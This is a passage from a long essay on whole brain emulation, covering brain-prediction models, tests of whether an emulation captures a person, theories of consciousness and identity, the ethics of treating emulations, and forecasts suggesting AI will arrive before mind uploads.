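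The approach could work for patterns that are similar across people or strongly tied to behaviour, but it looks much less promising for single neurons. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and many different patterns of firing among them would produce nearly the same signals outside the head. The team plans to test its model on new conditions and other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models. The most informative test would involve patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The model, trained without such recordings, would predict what the electrodes record.

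The Transmitter reports doubts about the project's feasibility and scientific value. As of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone. The doubts about scientific value apply to the whole approach, on which several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars. In The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate whether models that predict brain activity can also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026).

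Someone who wants a copy of a mind needs a model to cover the whole mind more than to explain how it works. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that most results so far come from one brain region or a few similar tasks. Scans also record only what the brain is doing at the time. Bradley, in *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, describes a program that uses fMRI to recreate the pictures people are looking at but can't recreate their memories or imagined scenes. In 140 hours, a participant would recall only a small fraction of a lifetime's memories.

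### Updating a twin is not the same as learning

In engineering, a digital twin stays accurate because new measurements keep correcting it. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* applies the same standard to brains and concludes that a twin's accuracy depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure and update in the twin. Such a twin can follow a person for years without containing any rule for how people learn, but once the measurements stop, for instance because the person has died, it can no longer change as the person would have.

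One project comes closer to modelling learning. Stanford HAI's *Digital twins offer insights into brains struggling with math* describes artificial networks trained to match the right and wrong answers of 45 children aged seven to nine, 21 of whom had mathematical learning disabilities. Matching a child's mistakes on one day does not show that the network would stop making them in the same order as the child. Researchers could test this by giving both the same lessons and comparing their later mistakes.

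| Model | Predicts new situations? | Learns as the person would? | Shares causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview agents | Attitudes fairly well, individual differences weakly | No, each answer starts from the same transcript | No |
| Sideloads | Little controlled evidence | No, the person edits the prompt | No |
| Centaur | Variations on familiar tasks, but not changed instructions | Partly, within one experiment | Probably not, since its memory limits differ from ours |
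| Mouse visual cortex model | Yes, including new kinds of images and new mice | No | It matches each neuron's responses but not how neurons affect each other |
| TRIBE v2 | Average responses of new people | No | Not shown |
| Stanford's planned model | Not yet tested | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

A model could partly meet the criterion in the last column. Even without neurons, it could capture how one brain region affects another, and researchers could check this by intervening. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes that neuroscientists perturb AI models much as they perturb laboratory animals. If Stanford's model correctly predicted what happens when doctors stimulate a region, without having seen such data in training, it would share some of the brain's causal structure at the level of regions. It would still lack the synapses, where most neuroscientists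 think a person's memories are stored.

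## How to tell whether a model has captured a person

Asking whether a model has captured a person can mean asking any of four questions. Does the model behave like the person? Does it do so for the same internal reasons? Is it conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be the model? Is it the same person, or just someone very similar? Experiments can help answer the first two questions, but even if a model passed every such experiment, philosophers would still disagree about the last two.

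Researchers have not agreed on a standard even for behaviour and mechanism. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that there is no consensus on what "good enough" means. Some of Brown's colleagues would accept a match in function, while others insist on biophysical accuracy.

### Tests of behaviour and mechanism

Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of tests. Some compare spike statistics in the model and the brain, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. These can expose software faults, such as simulation time steps that are too long, which can make neurons fire together artificially. Other tests come from psychology and measure memory, planning, language and movement. The model should match the person's scores rather than beat them, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

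In the Stanford interview study, participants repeated only 81 percent of their own answers two weeks later, so an emulation that matched 80 percent of a person's answers would do about as well as the person. Linssen and Koene also suggest testing an emulation soon after it starts running, because becoming an upload might change someone's goals and personality.

| Test | What success would suggest | How a poor model might still pass |
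|---|---|---|
| Predicting neural activity that the builders did not use | The model works beyond its own data | It forecasts patterns without reproducing their causes |
| Predicting the effect of an intervention | The model contains some of the right causes | The intervention is too similar to ones used to build it |
| Recalling private memories | The scan captured whatever stores them | It guesses, or draws on records the person left |
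| Learning a new skill at the person's pace, with similar mistakes | The update rules are right over days | The lessons are too short to reveal slow errors |
| Changing over years as the person might have | The update rules are right over the long term | Nobody knows how the person would have changed |

Behaviour alone can't show that a model works the way the person's brain does. A program could look up its answers in a vast table that lists the person's response to every possible history of inputs. It would behave exactly like the person, with none of the mechanisms of a brain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) therefore also compares what happens inside two systems when someone disturbs their internal parts.

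Interventions can also separate models that recordings cannot. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, demonstrate this with a simple equation for a system that has two stable states:

dx = [−(ax³ − cx − d) + bu] dt + σ dW

Here x is the system's state, u is an outside input, and b is how strongly the system responds to it. The last term adds random noise, and a, c and d set the positions of the stable states. If a = c = 1 and d = 0, the stable states are at x = −1 and x = 1. Suppose two people differ only in b, both start at x = −1, and the noise is negligible.

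| | Person A (b = 1) | Person B (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No input | Stays at −1 | Stays at −1 |
| Steady input of 0.5 | Switches to about 1.19 | Moves slightly, to about −0.84 |

Without input, b is multiplied by zero, so even an endless recording would not reveal its value. García Alanis and colleagues trained one artificial network on systems of this kind without inputs and another on systems with inputs, then adapted both to 20 new systems. With only two to five measurements of each new system, the network trained with inputs predicted responses better. Both networks had noise-free data, which nobody has for a brain, but noise would only make b harder to find.

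*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) recommends reserving some disturbances for the final test, and warns that a wrong model can look right if those disturbances cover too narrow a range. For a person, a varied set might include a night without sleep, a dose of a sedative and magnetic stimulation of part of the cortex.

### When small errors matter

Small chemical changes can alter a person a great deal. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum points out that drugs can quickly cause sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the brain's wiring. One rare mutation seems to have a lasting effect on character. In 1993 Han Brunner and colleagues described a Dutch family in which several men had a single-letter change in the gene for MAOA, an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and dopamine. The men had mild intellectual disability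 and were prone to impulsive aggression. An emulation with a similar error in one enzyme might keep a person's memories but not their temperament.

The effects of brain damage suggest that emulations could tolerate much larger errors. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebral cortex to treat severe epilepsy, and many of these children can still walk and talk afterward. People with Parkinson's disease usually notice symptoms only after losing a large share of the dopamine neurons in one part of the brain.

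These findings are compatible because scattered errors partly cancel out, while errors in the same direction do not. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, and a model gets the strength of each one wrong by about 10 percent. If the errors are random and independent, the total will be wrong by about 10/√10,000 = 0.1 percent. If every input is 10 percent too strong, the total will be 10 percent too high. A wrong update rule would shift many cells in the same direction, as a drug or a gene variant does, while scattered tracing errors are more like the loss of individual cells.

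But averaging may protect general abilities better than particular memories. Linssen and Koene warn that missed synapses could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. Children who recover from brain surgery also have months or years to relearn what they lost, and an emulation could relearn only if its learning rules were right.

### From worm to mouse to human

A sensible programme would start with the small-animal experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues propose. Before mapping a worm's wiring, a team could teach the worm to associate a smell with food. An emulation built from the map should then approach the smell. Experiments on flies and zebrafish larvae would test the same method on larger brains.

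Researchers could also test mouse emulations for individual memories. One team would train each of ten mice to turn left or right at a sound, choosing the direction by coin toss, and then scan its brain. A second team, not told the directions, would build the emulations and see which way each one turned. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024. The teams could also test whether the emulations learned a later task normally. Because the original mice would be dead, they would check whether the emulations learned about as fast, and with as much variation, as live mice with the same training.

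The human stage is harder because researchers could record only a tiny share of the person's neurons beforehand and could not return to the brain afterwards. The person could answer questions about private memories twice, to show how reliable those memories were, and leave the answers sealed. But this would cover only what the person could put into words and thought to write down.

An emulation's own report that nothing was missing would be weak evidence, because it could be sincere but wrong. People with brain damage are sometimes unaware of what they have lost, and some unknowingly invent memories to fill the gaps.

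Changes over years would be even harder to check. Even a perfect emulation would soon diverge from the original, so researchers could judge only whether its choices were plausible for that person. The best evidence about errors that emerge slowly would be the method's record in animals, which is a good reason to test it on mice first, even if scanning a human brain is already affordable.

### Would an emulation be conscious?

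Functionalists think that consciousness depends on what a system's parts do, whatever they are made of. The best-known argument for applying this to machines comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon device that responds to every input as the neuron did. They repeat this until the whole brain is silicon. The person behaves as before at every step and, at the end, still describes vivid experiences.

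If the person is no longer conscious at the end, consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron ended it, which is hard to believe. If it faded, then for a time the person had only faint experiences but described them as vivid, while reasoning as clearly as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious.

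Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, collects several replies. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion, since if consciousness depends on biology, it would change as the neurons were replaced. The person might not notice, because experience can change without any feeling of change. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that the devices could exist. Neurons release nitric oxide, for example, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. If no device can match a neuron in every situation, the person's behaviour would change during the operation, contrary to the argument's premise.

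Cao's objection is stronger against silicon implants than against emulations, because a program could simulate the gas along with everything else. Simulating the gas would require more computation, but that doesn't show that the emulation could not be conscious.

Integrated information theory (IIT) leads to a different answer. It measures how far a system's present state, as a whole, constrains its past and future beyond what its parts do separately. The measure applies to the physical system, not the program it runs. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a conventional computer would probably break down into many small parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever the software. Kanai and Ma cite work by Graham Findlay and colleagues, who applied the theory to a computer simulating a small logical system. The computer reproduced the system's function perfectly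 but not the causal structure that the theory identifies with consciousness.

According to integrated information theory (IIT), an emulation running on ordinary chips would have little or no consciousness. Chalmers's silicon brain could be fully conscious under IIT if its circuits affected one another as neurons do. But if engineers then moved the work of each silicon neuron onto a shared computer, consciousness would largely disappear under IIT, even though the person's behaviour would again stay the same.

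Supporters of the theory accept this result. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three devices that count coins equally well but differ in causal structure. On this view, nothing an emulation said or did could count as evidence that it was conscious. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) replies that scientists should choose the theory that best explains human consciousness, then apply it to machines. That is reasonable, but scientists have not yet settled on a theory.

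Seth defends a third position, biological naturalism, on which only living things are conscious. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, but a neuron's signalling is tied to the processes that keep the cell alive, and some spikes may even protect it from harmful by-products of its metabolism. If consciousness depends on such processes actually happening, simulating them in more detail will not make a computer conscious, just as simulating water does not make it wet.

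Kanai and Ma reply that the comparison with water assumes consciousness is like a storm's wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce, rather than like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs. If consciousness is more like addition, and the computer has the relevant causal organisation, then being a simulation doesn't rule out its being conscious. Anyone who denies that it is conscious has to identify what is missing. Seth's candidate is life, though he presents these arguments as reasons to doubt functionalism, not as a disproof of it.

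| View | Could an accurate emulation on ordinary chips be conscious? | What a model must copy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it | Yes | The way the brain monitors its own states |
| Global workspace theory, on which information is conscious when it is available to many processes, such as speech and planning | Yes | The way the brain shares information |
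| Integrated information theory | No, or barely | The brain's causal structure, in the hardware itself |
| Biological naturalism | No | Whatever features of living things matter, physically and not just in software |

Mandelbaum argues that an upload without feelings might also lack desires, and so do nothing. This is a problem for a model that contains only the connections between neurons. A program that also reproduced the effects of dopamine and other chemicals on the neurons that control movement would act as the person did, whether or not it felt anything.

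### Copies and personal identity

Suppose a clinic scans Maya's brain on Monday, destroying it, and on Tuesday starts two emulations from the same file, one in Oslo and one in Lima. Both remember Monday, and both pass every test. If both are Maya, they must be the same person. But by Wednesday they have different memories, and neither feels the other's pain. Nothing about either one makes it a better candidate for being Maya.

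Philosophers have offered four main answers:

- A person is a living organism. Maya died on Monday, and neither emulation is Maya.
- A person survives if exactly one future person continues their memories and character. Maya would have survived if the clinic had started only one emulation. This makes it odd that an event in Lima could decide who wakes up in Oslo.
- A person's life can branch. Two people shared Maya's life until Monday, and both survive.
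- Identity is not what matters. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what people should care about is the continuation of their memories, character and plans. Both emulations have this, even if neither is strictly Maya.

All four answers are compatible with the same test results, so better measurements won't show which is right. The choice still matters to anyone considering the procedure. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* compares a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. On Parfit's view, a good emulation would give Maya most of what makes survival worth wanting, but on the first view it would give her none.

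### How to treat an emulation that might be conscious

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In a passage quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, he recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. A laboratory that needs permission to cause pain to a mouse would then need permission to do the same to an emulated mouse.

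This rule is demanding when an emulation fails. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. If it would be wrong to let a person with the same damage die, it would be wrong to delete the emulation. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's warning that this could leave large numbers of emulation "patients". Unlike a human patient, a damaged emulation could be paused without losing any data, but Sandberg is unsure whether it would be acceptable for developers to store it and try to make a better one. The comparison with a human patient is less helpful for partial emulations, because nobody knows whether the equivalent piece of living brain would feel anything on its own.

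A working emulation raises further problems if its makers want to use it as a tool. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. At first Emma's thinking is barely coherent, and later it resembles dreaming or psychosis. The company then aligns Emma, shaping her goals to suit human interests. It erases her memory when she makes undesirable choices, changes her values, and destroys many copies of her. To test how she would behave after release, it has to convince her that she has been released.

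Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in this story:

- creating Emma for the company's own purposes
- destroying copies of her
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her constantly
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- denying her a political voice

They do not think the company could excuse all this by giving Emma pleasure, since a later copy's happiness does not compensate a copy the company has already deleted. Her consent would be worth little, because the company would have shaped the values that led her to give it. They conclude that building such systems should wait until people can answer these challenges, but they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

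The scale of the story is far beyond present hardware. One stage of Emma's training fits about 10 million years of experience into just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, that would take roughly a million emulations running at once, which would need more than 37 billion H100 chips. But the story is set in 2080, and most of the ten wrongs could also happen to a single emulation.

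The argument still has force if we are uncertain about consciousness. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's. They also think that even a 1 percent risk would be far more than people accept from an airline. Someone who relied on IIT or biological naturalism to go lower would need to be about 99 percent sure that one of them was right, and the evidence doesn't support that much confidence.

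An upload might avoid some of Emma's problems, because it would start with a coherent mind and the memory of having agreed to the procedure. Whether that agreement counts depends on whether the upload is the same person who agreed. If it is a new person, nobody asked for its consent. Its makers could reduce the risk of wronging it by asking again once it was running and pausing it if it objected, since they could reverse a pause but not a deletion.

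## Why AI arrives before uploads

The main reason to expect AI before uploads is that AI developers only have to make a useful system. They don't have to show that it has a particular person's memories or is the same person as someone who has died. De novo AI, which is designed without copying the brain, is already far ahead of emulation. The claim that AI partly copied from the brain will also arrive before uploads is mostly a forecast, because today's leading systems borrow little detail from the brain.

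### AI and emulation in late 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

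AI can also do a growing share of ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

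In 2026, emulation researchers finished two wiring maps of a fly's brain and nerve cord. They still have no faithful model of a worm with 302 neurons, and nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole vertebrate brain. AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the thinking work people do, has not arrived either. Claude fell short on most of the freelance projects it was given. But an upload would arrive before AGI only if AI progress stalled for a long time.

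### Some principles or every part

A serious error in modeling any important part of the brain could spoil an upload, while an AI developer can succeed with whichever ideas work.

Suppose an upload needs five separate advances, each with a 60 percent chance of arriving by a certain date. If the advances are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Suppose AI needs only one of three designs to work, and each also has a 60 percent chance. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. Real advances are not independent, because more money or better software would help with several at once. The more closely they are linked, the smaller the gap between the two chances. If they all succeeded or failed together, both chances would be 60 percent.

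Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, thought that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. Researchers already knew that the brain is a neural network that learns by reinforcement and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. Bostrom thought a few more such principles might be enough to build neuromorphic AI.

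Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that building brain-inspired AGI is far easier than understanding the brain. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than those of a tiny worm's nervous system. A full explanation of the worm's nervous system has to cover everything it does to help the worm survive, while an explanation of human intelligence has to cover only how people can do things like learn a language or write a program.

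Suppose one of a worm's neurons releases a molecule that very slightly changes how the worm twitches, making the worm harder for predators to see in a certain light. Biologists would struggle to tell whether the molecule helps the worm survive or is just waste. An AI developer can ignore such details, but someone building an upload can't be sure which ones are safe to leave out. Byrnes agrees that the human brain would be much harder to understand than the worm's if both had to be explained to the same standard.

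Byrnes also compares detailed brain simulation to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor. When a chip multiplies two numbers, thousands of its transistors may switch on or off. A program that tracks the voltage in each one needs many thousands of operations to find the answer, while a program that multiplies the numbers directly needs one. The programmer who writes the direct version also has to understand multiplication but not the physics of transistors. Similarly, AI that used the brain's algorithms could need much less computation than an emulation.

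The comparison assumes that the brain has algorithms simple enough to separate from its biology. Byrnes thinks it does, because most of the brain, including the cortex, seems to learn what it knows during life. A fairly simple learning rule could then produce a very complicated adult brain. If intelligence depends on thousands of circuits that evolution adjusted separately, developers would have to discover many more algorithms. Neuroscientists have not yet found the cortex's learning algorithm, and finding it could be very hard even if it is easier than understanding the whole brain.

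### Birds and aircraft

AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* compares the question to asking in 1900 whether the first flying machines would flap their wings. Studying birds could teach an engineer enough about aerodynamics to build a fixed-wing aircraft, which is much simpler than a mechanical bird. Anyone with a mostly working mechanical bird could also adapt it into an aeroplane.

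The Wright brothers watched how birds twist their wings to keep their balance and used the idea to control their aircraft, but they used propellers instead of flapping wings. No human-powered machine with flapping wings stayed in steady flight until 2010, when one built at the University of Toronto did so for about 19 seconds.

The comparison with flight works well for AI, because developers want useful thinking as engineers wanted flight. But flight is one example, chosen with hindsight, and people sometimes copy nature before they can design a substitute. Doctors were using penicillin from mould in the 1940s, but chemists first made it entirely from simple ingredients in 1957. Growing mould was much easier than designing the chemistry, whereas copying a brain is harder than anything AI developers have had to do so far.

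### Improving a score or matching a person

AI developers can train several versions of a system, measure how well each performs, and keep the best without knowing exactly why it is better. The builders of an upload have to match a particular person, so even an improvement, such as remembering names better than that person did, is an error.

Emulation researchers also get feedback more slowly than AI developers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* optimistically estimates that building, testing and improving a method on mice takes two months, which allows six attempts a year. AI developers can run many small experiments in a day.

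The advantage AI developers get from test scores is smaller when the brain being emulated is small. Zebrafish researchers can score their models against recorded activity, and fly researchers have used automatic training to find numbers missing from their models. Test scores can also mislead AI developers if a system gets better at the test without becoming more useful. The advantage is greatest over human uploading, because the scan destroys the brain that researchers would want to compare the upload with.

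### Chips and microscopes

AI companies can improve their systems by buying more chips, but a lack of chips is not what is holding up the first upload. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites a forecast that puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 18 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. If one emulation needs 37,500 to 62,500 H100s, 40 million could run about 640 to 1,070 emulations.

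Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, even if they were the much faster ones that engineers hope to build. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, according to a rough estimate from 2026.

Microscopes can work in parallel, as chips can. Twelve times as many microscopes could cut a year of imaging to a month, although preparing the tissue would still take several weeks. Scanning is slow partly because few people are paying for it. Money helps less with steps that must happen in order, such as finding a mistake in a mouse emulation, correcting the method and testing it again.

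### How much AI takes from the brain

The success of de novo AI does not show that neuromorphic AI will come before uploads. A rough tally from 2026 lists 20 major advances in deep learning, the technology behind today's leading models. By its count, neuroscience strongly influenced only two: the original idea of a neural network and a type of network widely used for images. Five others have a weak connection to the brain, and the remaining 13, including the transformer design behind most large language models, have none.

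A better model of a neuron would not by itself bring uploads before AI. A neuron is a component, like a transistor, and an engineer with good components would still not know how to assemble a mind. But engineers can also study how the brain arranges its neurons, and some parts of the brain are simpler than the whole. Anyone who could build an upload would also have the learning rules that AI developers need.

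Neuromorphic AGI will therefore probably become possible before uploading does, but it is less certain that anyone will build it first. If de novo AI reaches AGI soon, developers may have little reason to model AI on the brain, while some people will still want to be uploaded. Uploads could then arrive before neuromorphic AGI, or neuromorphic AGI might never be built.

### Loihi and SpiNNaker

Neuromorphic chips do not contain the brain's learning rules, although people often cite them as evidence that brain-like AI is close. The University of Pittsburgh's *Scaling a brain inspired approach to computing* explains that these chips keep memory close to the processing circuits, which communicate only when something happens. This can save energy when most of the simulated neurons are silent.

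SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, links a million simple processor cores through a network designed to carry spikes. Oliver Rhodes and colleagues used it to simulate, in real time, a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The model used typical wiring, not the measured wiring of one animal.

In 2025 Felix Wang and colleagues ran something closer to an emulation when they put the wiring of the whole adult fly brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Another group used Loihi 2 to run a language model with 370 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Neuromorphic chips can therefore also run AI that is not much like a brain.

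Intel's largest Loihi system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips and room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Holding a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,330 such systems. At Hala Point's maximum of 2,600 watts, they would use about 3.5 megawatts, compared with at least 26 megawatts for 37,500 H100s at full power. The saving would be real only if Loihi's simple neurons and synapses were detailed enough for an emulation, which nobody has shown.

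The engineer Kwabena Boahen argues in Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high performance computing?* that the success of neuromorphic systems depends on scaling them up as the semiconductor industry scaled up ordinary chips, partly by building in three dimensions. Byrnes doubts that AGI needs such hardware. A computer that used 10,000 times the human brain's roughly 20 watts would cost about $20 an hour to power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is cheap for an expert's work. Byrnes thinks there is a less than 10 percent chance that the first chip designed specifically for human-level AI will use spikes.

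### Money and people

Flourish, founded in 2025, is one of the best-funded companies trying to build AI copied from the brain. It raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). One of its founders, Thomas Reardon, is a neuroscientist.

Flourish wants to find the core algorithm the brain uses to learn and process information. It plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of the cortex. The company says a server graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that energy use more than tenfold. It also plans to offer a model that keeps learning on consumer devices. SiliconANGLE reports that Flourish expects a breakthrough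 within five years.

Bostrom expected this kind of overlap, in which brain-mapping tools are used to develop AI that needs only part of what they reveal. It is evidence that investors take the approach seriously, but not yet that it works. Neuroscientists have studied cortical columns for decades without agreeing on what the columns compute.

Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of Flourish's money, roughly $100 million. Schons thinks emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, would cost about the same. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. Spending on whole brain emulation is probably only in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so Flourish raised more in one round than the field is likely to spend in a decade at that rate.

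Whole brain emulation is also short of people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, and that the total is probably below 5,000 even with related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. A single workshop on neuroscience and AI in November 2024 drew 193 people in person and 1,749 online, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Summary* (2024). Most of them were probably not working on brain-inspired AI full time, but the attendance suggests that interest in it is much wider.

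A sudden increase in funding would not help whole brain emulation catch up with AI quickly, because new laboratories take years to build and staff. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that even a billion dollars would have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

### What forecasters expect

Predictions about copying the brain have a poor record. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, promised a simulated human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Surveys have produced much later dates. In a 2005 survey described in AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, 26 technology experts estimated when people could build machines functionally equivalent to a human brain. Such a machine could be an emulation or another kind of AI.

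In 2011 the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop on routes to advanced AI. The participants thought neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation. According to a later account, they put the probability at 85 percent, but this was the judgement of a small group with similar interests, made before most of the recent progress in AI.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when emulation might arrive by running a computer model many times with different random values for its uncertain inputs. The inputs covered computing needs, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and how these affect one another. Emulation usually needed less detail in the runs where it came early, and computing power was more often the obstacle in the runs where it came late.

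Sandberg's results assume that emulation is feasible, and his model's inputs predate the boom in AI chips. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes a 50 percent chance of emulation by 2064 to the 2008 roadmap, but AISafety.info gives 2064 as the median of Sandberg's own forecast, so the figure probably comes from that forecast instead.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts what kind of computer system would be the first to have conscious experience. The experts thought machine learning systems were the most likely to be first, although they considered brain simulations the most likely to be capable of consciousness in principle. Which kind will be conscious first is a different question from which will reach AGI first, and the survey probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously.

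Survey respondents gave brain simulation a slightly higher chance of being first than a category that included neuromorphic and quantum systems. This contradicts the 2011 group less directly than it seems to. The survey described neuromorphic systems as a type of computer architecture, so respondents could have counted a brain-inspired program on ordinary chips as machine learning.

Schons based a 2026 forecast on technology trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers. The forecast depends on someone first emulating a small brain, which Schons thinks could happen in three to eight years. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The costs are also uncertain, since Schons estimates in the same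 essay that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

Recent AI forecasts are much earlier. The AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), bases its dates mainly on signs that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious, giving a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026.

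| Forecast | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 technology experts, 2005 | Machines functionally equivalent to a human brain | Median of 2085 |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation, if feasible | Median of 2064 |
| Caviola and Saad, early 2025 | First conscious digital mind | Machine learning 50%, never 20%, brain simulation 15%, other 10% (medians, which need not add up to 100%) |
| Schons, 2026 | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
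| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Even Erdil's cautious date for AI is several years before Schons's optimistic date for emulation. Schons's forecast is also for a generic brain assembled from many people's data, which would be easier than an upload with one person's memories. None of these forecasts gives a date for neuromorphic AI, so they support the first half of the claim much better than the second.

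### Why emulation could still come first

Robin Hanson has long expected emulations to come first, and AISafety.info reports that as of 2024 he still thought they would arrive before other cheap forms of AGI. The case for this order rests partly on the idea behind the 2008 roadmap, that people could copy a brain without a theory of how intelligence works.

The case for emulation arriving first also relied on AI seeming to progress slowly. Hanson asked AI researchers how far their specialities had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years, which would leave plenty of time for emulation.

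Hanson began asking before large language models existed, and the results from 2026 are very hard to reconcile with an estimate of centuries of further work. The first emulations would also be expensive, at $75,000 or more an hour. Hanson's point about theory is stronger, but it applies less well to an emulated person who has to keep learning, because researchers would have to discover the rules by which synapses change.

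Emulation could also arrive first if AI progress stopped. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the two have different bottlenecks, so a technical dead end in deep learning might not delay emulation as much. Governments could also halt AI development. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* guesses that if emulations were useful, there would be a 10 percent chance that political conditions would allow a worldwide halt. The halt would have to last long enough for the small field of emulation research to finish its work without more advanced AI.

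Some people want to reverse this order. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* asked whether emulation or brain–computer interfaces could be sped up enough to produce human-like software before unaligned AGI. Few forecasts suggest there is enough time for this.

### How quickly AGI could produce an upload

If AGI comes first, it could make emulation arrive much sooner. AI already does much of the tracing and correction in brain mapping, and AGI could take over the rest. It could also design better experiments and find ways to simulate the molecules in a synapse with less computation.

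Schons doubts that these gains would multiply across the whole project, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the physical work would take if AGI already existed:

| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons and synapses change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature |
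| Test the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Each correction needs another scan and test |
| Scan a person and reconstruct the brain | 2 to 4 months | Tissue preparation and the number of microscopes |

The essay concludes that an upload would take about six months under very optimistic assumptions and could easily take more than a year. Its figures total 7 to 20 months if the steps happen one after another. The fastest version also assumes about $10 billion of equipment, molecular simulations that replace most experiments, and no serious mistakes.

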